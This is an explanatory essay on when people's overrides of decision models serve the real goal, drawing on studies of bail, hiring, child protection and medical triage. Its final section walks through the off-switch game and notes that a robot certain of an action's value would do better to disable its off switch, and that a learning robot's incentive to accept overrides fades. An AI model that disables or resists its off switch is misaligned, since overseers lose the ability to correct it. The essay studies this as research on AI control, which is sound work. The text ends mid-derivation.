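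The faulty scores were wrong even as predictions of the proxy, so a worker could notice the problem without special understanding of what children need. Overriding them was valuable, but it didn't correct a bad proxy. The study is therefore good evidence for keeping a person who can stop a malfunctioning model, but weaker evidence for overriding one that works as its designers intended.

Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, cites research suggesting that child-welfare workers' overrides can also reduce racial disparities. This may bring decisions closer to the goal, particularly if the label partly reflects which families the authorities already watch. But the disparity could shrink because workers spared Black families needless investigations or because they missed Black children in danger, so a smaller disparity doesn't by itself show that decisions improved.

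Riley's own research found a different problem, which affects any count of overrides. She interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial services and visited eight jurisdictions, mostly to study the officers who prepare risk scores for judges. Virginia's pretrial officers can formally override a recommendation if they explain why in writing. They can also change the result without a formal override, by how they interpret the inputs. One question asks whether the defendant works at least 20 hours a week. An officer told Riley that the point was surely whether a job gave structure to the person's time, so work should count even if they paid no tax on the income.

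This officer used knowledge of the goal before the model had made any recommendation, so if the judge then accepts the score, the records will show no override. The records can also miss actions taken for less admirable reasons. Some officers suspected that jail staff reported defendants as having declined an interview simply to avoid arranging one. Without an interview the defendant gets no score, and a judge may take this as a sign of not cooperating.

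### How the cases compare

The table compares the cases. At the software company, the model overrode the people, so the last column for that case compares the people's own choices with the model's.

| Decision | Proxy | Was there a real gap between proxy and goal? | Did people know the goal? | Did their overrides serve it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bail | Missed court dates and new arrests | Small, because the law allows only one aim | Yes | No for about 90% of judges, yes for about 10% |
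| Restaurant inspections | Violations found | Moderate: travel, overdue visits, danger to health | Yes | No measurable benefit |
| Service jobs | Time in the job | Probably small | Probably | Usually not |
| Software jobs | Passing the interview | Apparently small | Probably | No, the model chose better |
| Sentencing in Virginia | Reoffending | Large: blame and fair punishment | Yes, though they may have disagreed with the legislature | Possibly for young defendants, not for Black defendants |
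| Child protection | Predicted risk from past records | Large: a child's safety and needs | Probably | They caught faulty scores; wider benefits are uncertain |

Overrides did worst where the proxy was close to the goal, as the rule for a single decision predicts. If the model misses very little, most of a person's impression that it got a case wrong will be error. Suppose the omitted payoff has a standard deviation of 3 and the person's errors have one of 10. The person should then count only about a twelfth of each impression, but few people discount their impressions that much. The bail judges and hiring managers acted as though they had much more to add.

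A large gap between the proxy and the goal doesn't guarantee that overrides work well. The inspectors had several legitimate aims beyond the proxy, and their overrides didn't measurably advance any of them. In sentencing and child protection, the case for overrides is stronger partly because nobody has measured the goal well enough to show that overrides failed. Researchers could reach a firm verdict on the bail judges because the law had reduced the judges' goal to something a court can record.

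## How a score changes what people aim at

Most of the judges, inspectors and hiring managers in those studies trusted their own judgement too much. A model can also cause the opposite failure, in which people who know the goal stop acting on it once they see the proxy. Suppose a government lends money for home repairs to people whom banks turn down, and its loan officers know that this means taking risks. Once they see a predicted risk of non-payment beside each name, they may start refusing the people the scheme was meant to help.

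A score can change what a loan officer aims at in at least three ways. It may draw the officer's attention to the risk of non-payment, which it measures, and away from the scheme's purpose. Following the recommendation may protect the officer from blame if the loan goes bad. The recommendation may also become the default, so that officers have to explain only the decisions that depart from it.

The rule for a single decision shows how these differ. A person should override when k·s, their discounted impression of the omitted payoff, is greater than the model's lead, d. Someone who has come to give the omitted payoff only half its proper weight will override only when k·s is above 2d. Someone who must write an explanation, and dislikes this as much as losing f points, will override only when k·s is above d + f. Fear of blame also raises the threshold, by an amount that depends on how likely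 other people are to notice a bad outcome.

With the earlier numbers (σ_u and σ_e both 10) and a lead of 5, halving the weight cuts the share of overrides from 24% to 8%, and their value from 1.00 to 0.64 per case. A 5-point penalty for having to explain an override has the same effect at that lead. At a lead of zero, halving the weight changes nothing, but the penalty still cuts overrides from 50% to 24%. The remedies also differ, because reminding people of the goal won't help if they already remember it but fear press criticism.

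### Scores and attention

A score can change both people's priorities and their beliefs, which makes a change in priorities hard to show. A loan officer who sees a high risk score and refuses the loan may only have learned that the applicant is riskier than they seemed. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment designed to separate the two effects. The 2,140 participants, members of the American public recruited online, each judged a series of either bail cases or applications for government home-improvement loans. The instructions explained what they had to balance, such as the risk of non-payment against the aim of helping low-income applicants.

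Some participants saw a model's risk score for each case and others didn't. In each group, three-quarters made decisions and the rest estimated the risk. The researchers used the estimators' average for each case as the risk that the deciders perceived, because asking the deciders for an estimate would itself have made them think about risk. They could then compare decisions made with and without a score at the same level of perceived risk.

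In the loan cases, the score made participants' risk estimates more accurate and lowered the average estimate from 38.5% to 24.3%. Rejections should have fallen sharply, but the rate barely changed (22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it). For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the score raised the chance of rejection from 8.7% to 18.8%. In a simulation, Green and Chen estimated that participants would have rejected 14.9% of applicants if the score had changed only their beliefs about risk, compared with 23.2% when it also changed their priorities.

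In the bail cases, the score made decisions depend more strongly on risk. It lowered the chance of detention by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points for one at 60%. Detention fell overall, but the change in priorities helped white defendants more than Black defendants, widening the gap between their detention rates by 1.9 points.

Participants didn't seem to notice any of this. Those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who hadn't.

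The loan result is more worrying than the bail result because lending to risky applicants was part of the goal. Whether the bail result is a mistake depends on how much weight the law gives to liberty, and a judge who may consider only the risk of misconduct ought to respond to that risk. One weakness of the loan result is that the people who estimated risk earned up to a dollar extra for accuracy, so they had more reason to study the score than the deciders did. If the deciders had largely overlooked the score, their rejection rate would also have barely moved, and they would have looked more cautious than they were.

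The participants weren't professionals either, but Green and Chen cite an experiment in which 340 judges passed simulated sentences. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. This suggests professionals respond to scores too, but the experiment couldn't show whether the assessment had changed the judges' beliefs or their priorities.

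### A recommendation without a new prediction

Green and Chen's participants saw a score and no recommendation. In Kentucky, judges already had scores when the state added a recommendation. From March 2011, court officers there scored each defendant with a twelve-question checklist, which *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces. A new charge while another case was pending added 7 points, for example, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added 2. An officer phoned the judge and could report the defendant's risk as low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without demanding money. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants and didn't change the checklist.

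Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, uses about 131,000 of these cases to isolate the effect of the recommendation. The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants whom judges released without money bail rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 31%, with no similar rise for high-risk defendants. Judges could already learn the level of risk without the recommendation, which suggests that recommendations do more than convey predictions.

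Defendants with 13 and 14 points are nearly identical on the checklist, but only those with 13 got the recommendation. Before the law, judges were already 6.5 percentage points more likely to waive money bail just below this line than just above it, partly because the label changed from "moderate" to "high" at that line. After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The increase of 6.2 percentage points is about 40% of the share of defendants just above the line who avoided money bail, which was 16%.

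That figure may be too high, because the law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimated how often judges had ignored it from the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after. If judges responded to the label the same way whenever they heard it, they were already using it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

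At the upper line, the label could explain at most the whole earlier gap of 6.5 points, or 8.1 points if every judge had used it. The law extended the label to the remaining 20% of cases, which adds at most 0.2 × 8.1 = 1.6 points. The recommendation itself therefore raised releases without money bail by 4.6 to 6.2 points, or 30–40%. These limits don't allow for uncertainty in the estimated gaps, and the earlier gaps are quite uncertain because they rest on less than three months of data.

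A second check, which doesn't depend on them, uses defendants who faced only a minor charge and had no points, so the judge learned nothing new from the words "low risk". Judges had released 66% of these defendants without money bail, and this share also rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright's explanation is that a recommendation to release lets the judge share the blame with the legislature if the defendant then commits a crime. Everyone can see that mistake, but if the judge demands money bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody can find out whether release would have been safe.

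The results fit that account, but they also fit others. The law made the recommendation a weak default, because judges had to give a reason for departing from it, but saying "flight risk" on the phone was enough. Judges may also have taken the law as what the legislature wanted and felt bound to respect it. The comparison shows that a recommendation can change decisions without a new prediction, but it doesn't show which of these reasons explains the change.

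Kentucky's recommendation moved judges towards the legislature's goal of jailing fewer people. This effect depended on where the legislature set the cutoff for recommending leniency. About 90% of defendants scored below the cutoff of 14. A cutoff of 4 would have matched the judges' existing practice, and a cutoff of 2 would have recommended leniency less often than judges already showed it, even with the same predictions.

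Many judges still resisted the recommendation. The American Constitution Society (2018) reports that the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who got out before trial rose by only 4 percentage points, from 63% to 67%. It would have risen by 37 points if judges had always followed the recommendation.

### Blame and elections

Elections offer a more direct test of the effect of blame, because they change the consequences of a mistake for a judge without changing the defendants. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) studied bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain a high-risk defendant, but they returned to their usual practice soon afterwards.

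Judges seem to be protecting themselves when they follow the tool more closely before an election, since an opponent can easily attack a judge who released someone against its advice. They might also become harsher before an election if they had no tool, and the pattern alone doesn't rule that out. Either way, misconduct rates hardly changed during the few weeks when judges followed the tool more under public scrutiny. One might have expected better results, because judges in the earlier bail study did worse than the tool when they overrode it.

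Other evidence suggests that these pressures are often modest. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) finds that, in a randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment, seeing the recommendations raised the judge's agreement with them by only 5.6 percentage points. A research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute criticises studies for often assuming, without evidence, that people rely on such tools uncritically, when judges vary widely in how far they follow them. A score also protects officials from blame only if other people respect it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) points out that scores can misrepresent risk in ways that damage the legitimacy of the officials who use them.

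### When human oversight becomes the excuse

Just as a judge can blame the score, the agency that bought the model can blame the judge. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green, who ran the bail and loan experiment with Chen, reviewed 41 policies that require a person to oversee a government algorithm. He argues that people mostly can't do what the policies ask of them, and that by promising a safeguard, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial models and for vendors and agencies to escape responsibility for the harm.

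One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because they remained free to disagree with it. If seeing the score changes how judges weigh risk, that freedom protects defendants less than the court supposed. Some direct evidence also suggests that a human presence reassures people more than it should. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) cites work by Sele and Chugunova suggesting that people are more willing to use an automated system with a person in the loop, but that including the person may make its decisions less accurate.

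Green would require agencies to show that a model is appropriate for the decision at all and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review and approve these justifications before the agency could use the model. Policy still relies on the simpler safeguard of human review, which *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes as quickly becoming the default in American rules for government AI.

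The best reply is that Green's evidence shows bad oversight failing, but not how well good oversight could work. The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025), the EU's privacy watchdog, accepts that adding a person doesn't by itself improve decisions and shouldn't be a way to deflect accountability. But it attributes many of the failures to poor implementation and to overseers' lack of control over the system, both of which agencies can address. Overseers do catch some errors, as the hotline workers in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) did when a fault corrupted the scores they were given. Removing the person wouldn't fix a faulty system, and nobody would be left to stop its errors.

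This is a strong argument against removing people, but Green's proposal doesn't require that. It would stop an agency from counting a person as a safeguard before anyone has shown that the person is one. That seems right for a model with a bad proxy. The care programme's cost model would have passed a rule that merely required a doctor's review, although doctors corrected very little of its bias. When critics reported the bias, the developer replied that the model's recommendation was only one of many pieces of information doctors were meant to use. Albright answers that Kentucky's judges also had plenty of other information, and a recommendation still changed what they did.

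### Choosing between a score, a recommendation and silence

If advice changes how people decide, its designers should plan for the decision people will make after seeing it. The most accurate recommendation may not be the most helpful. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tested this in an online hiring game. The 1,083 participants decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants, some good and some bad, and could earn a bonus for a correct decision.

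Participants knew which job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who made perfect use of only the job, or only the personality type, would be right 76% of the time. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five groups. Everyone could see how job and personality together determined ability, and those who received advice could also see how their algorithm chose it.

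| Arm | Advice by personality type | Correct decisions | Decisions against the advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | None | 69.5% | – |
| Predictive | Reject A; hire B, C, D and E | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Complementary | Reject A and E; hire B, C and D | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Triage | Reject A; hire D and E; silent on B and C | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary triage | Reject A and E; hire D; silent on B and C | 80.1% | 28.2% |

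The predictive algorithm gave the advice that would be right most often if everyone followed it. People who received it did about as well as the algorithm would have done alone. The complementary algorithm differed only in its advice on type E. At least half of all type E applicants were good, but most of those who weren't engineers were bad. Participants hardly needed help with engineers, so its advice on type E was chosen to be best for the other applicants. Always following it would have meant turning away good engineers, but participants usually overrode it for engineers, and their share of correct decisions rose by more than five points.

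The two triage algorithms gave no advice where the participant's own knowledge was likely to be the better guide. Complementary triage should have worked best, since a perfectly rational participant would have made only one mistake in 25 with it. It did slightly worse than the simpler complementary advice, although the difference could easily be due to chance. McLaughlin and Spiess suspect that its complexity hurt people's performance. Of the 961 participants who received advice, 376 failed a question about how their algorithm worked, and the benefits were clear only among those who passed.

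In the game, the proxy and the goal were the same. Participants had extra information about the cases, they knew exactly what the algorithm lacked, and nobody would blame them for a bad hire. The experiment therefore shows that selective advice can help, but it doesn't show that such advice would overcome a judge's fear of losing the next election.

Extending the method to real decisions carries a further risk. When a designer has only records of past decisions made without advice, McLaughlin and Spiess propose learning where people tend to make mistakes and recommending a different choice in those cases. This works if the records show which decisions were mistakes. Records of medical costs don't, so a system that learned from them would advise against the overrides that the care programme needed.

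A designer who knows roughly what the proxy omits can choose more carefully when to give a recommendation. A recommendation makes sense when the designer knows the goal better than the people deciding, or has the authority to set it, as Kentucky's legislature did. When the person deciding knows something important that the model can't take into account, it may be better to give no recommendation, provided that person then looks at the case. The hospital could have withheld its recommendation for patients with several diagnoses and few appointments, and asked a doctor to read their files.

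Showing only a score may not be a neutral compromise, because Green and Chen's participants saw only a score and it still appeared to change their priorities. Showing a second score for something the first one omits, such as predicted illness beside predicted cost, might balance the effect. An organisation could also ask people to explain why they followed a sample of the recommendations, so that overriding is not the only choice that needs a reason. None of these experiments tested either idea.

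They didn't test advice from a language model either. Such advice can include a persuasive argument for the recommendation, which the person can also use as an explanation if the decision goes wrong. That could strengthen all three mechanisms. It could also help a person who knows the goal to notice what is missing from the argument, which is much harder with only a number.

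## Testing whether overrides served the goal

If evaluators score overrides on the proxy, they will count a good override made for the sake of the goal as an error. If they don't use the proxy, people can excuse any error by saying that it served a goal the records don't measure. Judges in criminal courts often override risk scores, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only limited evidence on when this improves or worsens decisions.

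### Ten overrides scored two ways

Suppose a doctor overrides the care programme's cost model ten times, each time giving a place to patient B instead of the model's choice, patient A. The table below uses invented data to score each override on cost (whether B ran up the larger bill) and need (whether B needed the place more).

| Override | Why the doctor preferred B | Scored on cost | Scored on need |
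| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | New cancer diagnosis, not yet in the claims | Right | Right |
| 2 | Routine surgery booked for next month | Right | Wrong |
| 3 | Several diagnoses, few appointments | Wrong | Right |
| 4 | No way of getting to the clinic | Wrong | Right |
| 5 | Stopped taking insulin because of its price | Wrong | Right |
| 6 | Lives alone and keeps falling | Wrong | Right |
| 7 | "Seemed worse than the file suggests" | Wrong | Wrong |
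| 8 | "Seemed worse than the file suggests" | Right | Right |
| 9 | Kept asking for a place | Wrong | Wrong |
| 10 | Has been the doctor's patient for years | Wrong | Wrong |

The overrides look harmful when judged on cost, where the doctor was right three times and the model seven, but on need the doctor was right six times and the model four.

The hospital has bills but no record of need, so it sees only the cost column. Seven overrides failed on cost. Four of them were good and three were bad, but the hospital can't tell which from the bills. If it blames the doctor for all seven, it will discourage the good ones. If it accepts "untreated need" as an explanation, the doctor can use it for all seven. Scoring on cost also rewards override 2, although B was already getting good care.

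### Outcomes that never happened

Even the data on the proxy can be incomplete, because a decision can affect whether its outcome is observed, a problem known as selective labels. A defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so a simple tally includes lenient overrides that went wrong but not harsh ones that did.

Evaluators can estimate a range for how many detained defendants would have missed court by comparing judges who receive similar cases, for example because a rota assigns them. Suppose two judges each see 100 defendants with much the same records. The lenient judge releases 95, of whom 4 miss court. If the lenient judge had released the other 5 too, between 4 and 9 would have missed court, and the same range applies to the strict judge's defendants because they are similar. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 3 miss court, so between 1 and 6 of the 20 detained (5% to 30%) would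 have missed court.

With real data, evaluators need far more than 100 cases per judge, or chance differences between the two groups will obscure any real difference. The range can also be wide. The bail study that extended a straight line across judges got a single figure instead of a range, but it had to assume that the line continued.

Evaluators can also test a model on the lenient judge's cases. They take the 95 released defendants, whose outcomes they know, and treat the 15 with the highest predicted risk as detained. That leaves 80, the same number the strict judge released. If only 2 of them missed court, the model did better than the strict judge. The comparison is fair as long as the lenient judge wasn't unusually good at choosing the first five people to detain.

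### Checking the gains on other outcomes

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used comparisons like this to study bail in New York City. Judges there are supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court, so the researchers trained their model to predict missed court dates. In one simulation, following the model would have cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. Alternatively, the city could have jailed up to 41.9% fewer people with no increase in missed court dates.

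The judges might have objected that they cared about more than missed court dates. Suppose they jailed some people who would have come to court, because they thought those people were violent. A model that released them and jailed likely absentees instead would reduce missed court dates but increase violent crime. Kleinberg and colleagues called this problem *omitted payoff bias*, and they tested for it by checking how the model's choices would have affected outcomes it wasn't trained on. They found that every category of crime would have fallen, including violent crime, and that the city could have reduced racial disparities in jailing at the same time.

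This result is stronger than it may look, because it holds however much a judge cares about each kind of crime. Write G₁, G₂ and so on for the model's gain on each outcome, and w₁, w₂ and so on for how much each one matters. The total gain is

w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + …

If every G is positive and no weight is negative, the total can't be negative, so people don't have to agree on the weights. They would have to agree if some gains were positive and others negative. For example, if the model prevented 100 missed court dates but allowed 5 more violent crimes, the judges' choices would be better for anyone who thought one violent crime was worse than 20 missed court dates.

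The check covers only recorded outcomes, so a judge who released people to let them keep their jobs would get no credit for it. The simulation also had to estimate outcomes for jailed defendants from those of released defendants with similar records, which overstates the model's performance if judges had noticed real dangers that the records didn't show. The result describes the judges' decisions as a whole, so some judges may still have made many good exceptions.

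The care programme's doctors would do poorly on the same check, because the patients they chose were no sicker than randomly chosen patients with similar scores.

### Mistakes that no permitted payoff can excuse

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) takes a different approach, which doesn't require evaluators to know what a judge wants. Evaluators specify a class of possible payoffs and check whether any of them could explain the judge's decisions. If none could, the judge is making mistakes even by the judge's own standards.

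In the bail example, each payoff function gives a weight to two errors, detaining someone who would have come to court and releasing someone who then misses court. As with treating pneumonia, these weights set a threshold, and the judge should release anyone whose chance of missing court is below it. Judges can choose any weights, including different ones for different groups, such as younger and older defendants. They can also know things about a defendant that aren't in the records.

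Suppose the 20 people with low predicted risk whom the strict judge detained in the earlier example all belonged to one such group, say white defendants over 25. At most 30% of them would have missed court. Suppose the judge also released people from the same group with high predicted risk, and 40% of them missed court. If the judge had accurately released everyone below some risk threshold and detained everyone above it, the threshold would have to be at least 40% to fit the releases and at most 30% to fit the detentions, which is impossible. Private information can't explain the choices either, because using it well would have lowered the rate of missed court dates among those released and raised it among those detained.

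In general, a judge's decisions are consistent with some payoff in the class only if, within each group,

highest rate of missed court dates among released defendants ≤ lowest upper limit on that rate among detained defendants

where the comparison runs over all levels of predicted risk.

This test requires two assumptions. Evaluators must limit which facts about a defendant can change the payoffs. If every fact could, each kind of defendant would have its own threshold, and some set of payoffs would justify almost any pattern of decisions. Evaluators must also limit what the missing outcomes could have been, for example by comparing judges. Otherwise, all the detained defendants might have missed court if released, and the judge might have known it.

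In the 2022 version of the paper, Rambachan suggests choosing the relevant facts by following earlier research, by considering which facts should matter by legal or social standards, or by trying several lists of facts to see how much the answer changes. An organisation testing overrides could use the second approach and decide in advance which facts justify treating people differently. An employee could then still defend an override by citing an unusual goal, but only one the organisation had agreed to recognise.

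Rambachan applied the test to the 25 judges who heard the most bail cases in New York between 2008 and 2013. Each heard at least 5,000, which was too few to compare defendants with identical records because the data contained 134,062 combinations of characteristics. Rambachan therefore sorted defendants into ten bands of predicted risk, using a model trained on other judges' cases. The table shows how many judges failed the test after a correction for the number tested.

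| Facts that could change the payoffs | Judges shown to make mistakes |
| --- | --- |
| None | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Race | 6 of 25 (24%) |
| Race and age | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Race and whether the charge was a felony | 8 of 25 (32%) |

The last row is surprising, because allowing for more excuses should make mistakes harder to prove. A likely reason for the result is that the bands of predicted risk also changed from row to row.

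These percentages are far below the 90% of judges who did worse than the tool in the other bail study, partly because this test is much easier to pass. A judge passes if any permitted payoff, combined with any private information, could explain the decisions, so passing is weak evidence of skill. Failing is strong evidence of mistakes, provided the list of facts is right and the judge cares about the outcome in the data. The test would be much weaker for sentencing, where judges can properly consider many more facts and aims.

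For every judge who failed the test, the clearest evidence of mistakes involved defendants in the top or bottom fifth of predicted risk. Where the data were informative, these judges acted as though the safest and riskiest defendants were more alike than they were. In Rambachan's simulations, letting an algorithm decide only those extreme cases never made outcomes worse, and improved the worst-case result by up to 20%. Replacing the same judges entirely lowered the worst-case result by up to 25% under some weightings of the possible errors, perhaps because the judges knew something useful about the defendants in the middle. A court might therefore restrict bail overrides for the safest and riskiest defendants and leave judges free to override the algorithm for the rest.

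### Do experts know something the model doesn't?

A person can make worse decisions than a model and still know something useful that the model can't learn. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces a test for this. Suppose two patients have identical records, and a doctor admits one to hospital and sends the other home. Only one turns out to need hospital care. A doctor who knew nothing beyond the records would admit the right patient half the time. With 20 such pairs, that doctor would have only about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right.

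Few patients have identical records, so the test pairs patients whose records are very similar. A computer then swaps the doctor's two decisions in each pair with probability ½, recalculates the doctor's errors, and repeats this many times. If the real decisions contain fewer errors than 99% of the shuffled versions, the doctor was probably using information that isn't in the records. But if the paired records differ too much, the doctor may have been responding to those differences instead.

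Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had to decide whom to admit, and a standard risk score from 0 to 23 was available for comparison. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and sending a patient home as wrong if the patient died or came back to hospital in that time. Because returning patients appear in the records, selective labels were less of a problem than they are in bail decisions.

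| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Patients in danger who were admitted | Other patients sent home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Doctors' decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if the score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if the score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors made the fewest correct decisions and admitted many people unnecessarily. But at most values of the score, their decisions still helped to predict which patients with that score were in danger, so the doctors added information that the score lacked. Their decisions also helped to predict danger within groups of patients whom no simple decision tree could tell apart.

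The last row shows why counting correct decisions is a poor test of the goal. Admitting only patients with scores above 7 gives the most correct decisions, but it sends home more than a quarter of those in danger. It ranks first only because a wasted admission and a missed emergency each count as one error.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, looked for cases where experts can help. They compared radiologists with eight leading models at detecting a collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, the radiologists did about as well as the models. But all eight models gave a positive result for the same 148 patients (29.6%), and the radiologists could partly tell these patients apart where the models couldn't.

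The radiologists should not necessarily have overruled the models. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 patients had the condition. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 who didn't, but missed 17 of those who did. The radiologist was therefore right about 107 patients and the models about 106, so overruling the models would be a mistake if a missed case were much worse than a false alarm.

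The radiologist's opinion is more useful as evidence than as a decision. Without it, each of the 148 patients has a 72% chance of having the condition. The chance rises to 79% if the radiologist says yes and falls to 49% if the radiologist says no. Alur and colleagues prove that, in a group that no model can divide, using the expert's opinion in this way reduces the average squared error by at least

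4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)²

compared with the best model, where Y is the true answer, Ŷ is the expert's opinion, and Cov is their covariance, a measure of how closely they move together. Here the guaranteed reduction is about 0.012, from an error of 0.203 for a forecast of 72% for everyone. But if doctors should treat any patient whose risk is above 1%, they should treat all 148 whatever the radiologist thinks.

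The "truth" in this study was the majority opinion of five other radiologists, so the comparison couldn't detect errors that most radiologists share.

Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method concerns a "well-defined loss function" and doesn't capture people who care about several things, such as fairness as well as accuracy. It also isn't designed for predictions that affect the outcome. Suppose a doctor in the care programme sees pairs of patients with identical records and always chooses the one who is going without care. Those patients will tend to have smaller bills, so if evaluators measure errors by cost, the doctor will do worse than the shuffled versions despite knowing who needs help. The test can detect case information only about the outcome the evaluators choose, so it misses any knowledge of the goal which that outcome leaves out.

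### A protocol for new overrides

All these methods rely on old records, which rarely include people's reasons for overriding. An organisation can learn much more if it plans its evaluation before the overrides happen.

Anyone who overrides the model should record the reason before anyone knows the outcome. A short form is enough, with a forecast of the proxy, what the model left out, and how sure the person is. For override 3 in the invented table, the doctor might write "low bill likely, but going without care". Where the person disagreed with the model about cost, evaluators can then check the actual cost. For other disagreements, they can look for evidence of untreated need. A written reason stops people from inventing an excuse afterwards, but it doesn't prove that they were sincere, and staff will soon learn which reasons their managers like. The organisation should also collect forms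 for a sample of decisions that followed the model, to compare with the overrides.

Where it is ethical, some overrides should be granted or refused at random. When a doctor asks to give patient A's place to patient B, the hospital could grant a random half of these requests and compare what happens to both patients when requests are granted and when they are refused. This gives the clearest evidence of what overriding causes, because only chance separates the two sets of requests. Such a trial is easiest to defend when places are scarce and the two patients have similar claims. A court couldn't decently jail someone at random after a judge had decided to release them, although it could assign cases to judges at random. Trials also need many cases. If overrides reduced the share of pairs with an emergency admission from 30% to 25%, the hospital would need about 2,500 requests to have an 80%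 chance of detecting the difference. Even a trial that large would measure only the outcomes that somebody chose to record.

For that reason the hospital should track several partial outcomes, such as emergency admissions, blood pressure, missed appointments and patients' own reports of their health. If overrides improve all of these outcomes, they help however the outcomes are weighted. If the results are mixed, the verdict depends on the weights, so the hospital should set them before seeing the results to avoid favouring whichever outcome happened to improve. With ten unrelated outcomes and the usual 5% significance threshold, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will appear to change when none has. Like costs and diagnoses, most of these outcomes are recorded only if the patient has some contact with the health system.

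A panel of experienced staff can judge more directly whether an override served the goal. The panel would read a sample of paired patient files and decide which patient needed the place more, without knowing which one the model preferred, which one the doctor chose or what happened next. It could probably distinguish overrides 3 to 6 in the table from override 10, which no set of bills could do. However, the panel can't see what the doctor noticed in the room unless the doctor wrote it down, and even two panels that agreed could share the doctor's prejudices. The sample should include cases in which the doctor followed the model, because only those can show overrides that should have happened but didn't.

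Some results take years to appear. A measure that stops after 30 days, as in the study of bleeding patients, can't show whether a nurse's attention prevented a stroke three years later. Checking the same patients again later can reveal such benefits, as well as harms from decisions that looked successful at first. But by then some patients will have moved away, others will have had new treatments, and the hospital may have replaced the model. Only the randomised cases will still give a fair comparison, and only if the hospital can trace most patients in both groups. The hospital should decide at the start when to do the later check and which outcomes to measure, and record which version of the model each doctor overrode.

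## Models that learn the goal from being overridden

The care programme's cost model doesn't learn from the doctors who override it. If a doctor enrols a patient with several diagnoses and few appointments, the developers later retrain the model on the patient's low bill but not on the doctor's decision. A system could instead treat that decision as evidence of the programme's goal. It would start with an uncertain estimate of the goal and revise that estimate after each override. Because doctors make mistakes, it would also have to estimate how strong the evidence from each override is, and it might eventually be right to ignore one.

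### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) study a very simple version of this. An AI system, which they call a robot, can take an action worth U to a person. The person knows U but can't write down the whole goal, so the robot has only a probability for each possible value of U. The robot aims to do whatever is best for the person, and it has three options. It can act without consulting the person, propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which is worth 0.

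Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so the average is 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does better by leaving the off switch working, even though it expects the action to be good.

In general, waiting improves on the robot's next best option by

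min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

Here that is 4, the smaller of the robot's gain over switching itself off (6) and its gain over acting at once (4). It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly.

The argument holds only if the robot is uncertain about U and the person's choice depends on U. If the robot were certain that the action was worth 10, waiting could only do harm, because the person might stop it by mistake, so the robot would do better to disable the switch. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, regardless of what the action was worth, waiting would yield only 1.

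If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean d (above zero) and standard deviation τ, the gain from waiting is τφ(d/τ) − dΦ(−d/τ). The same formula gave the value of a doctor's right to override, because in both cases the gain comes from stopping the model's choice when the alternative is better. With a mean of 2, the gain is 3.07 when τ is 10, 1.15 when τ is 5 and 0.01 when τ is 1. A robot that learns from overrides becomes more certain over time, so its incentive to allow them gradually disappears.

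Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated robots with different amounts of uncertainty and found that the robots produced the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened a robot's incentive to wait but made it less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

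### When the person may be wrong

People make mistakes with off switches too. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability q, whether the action is good or bad, waiting yields

0.6 × 10 × (1 − q) − 0.4 × 10 × q = 6 − 10q

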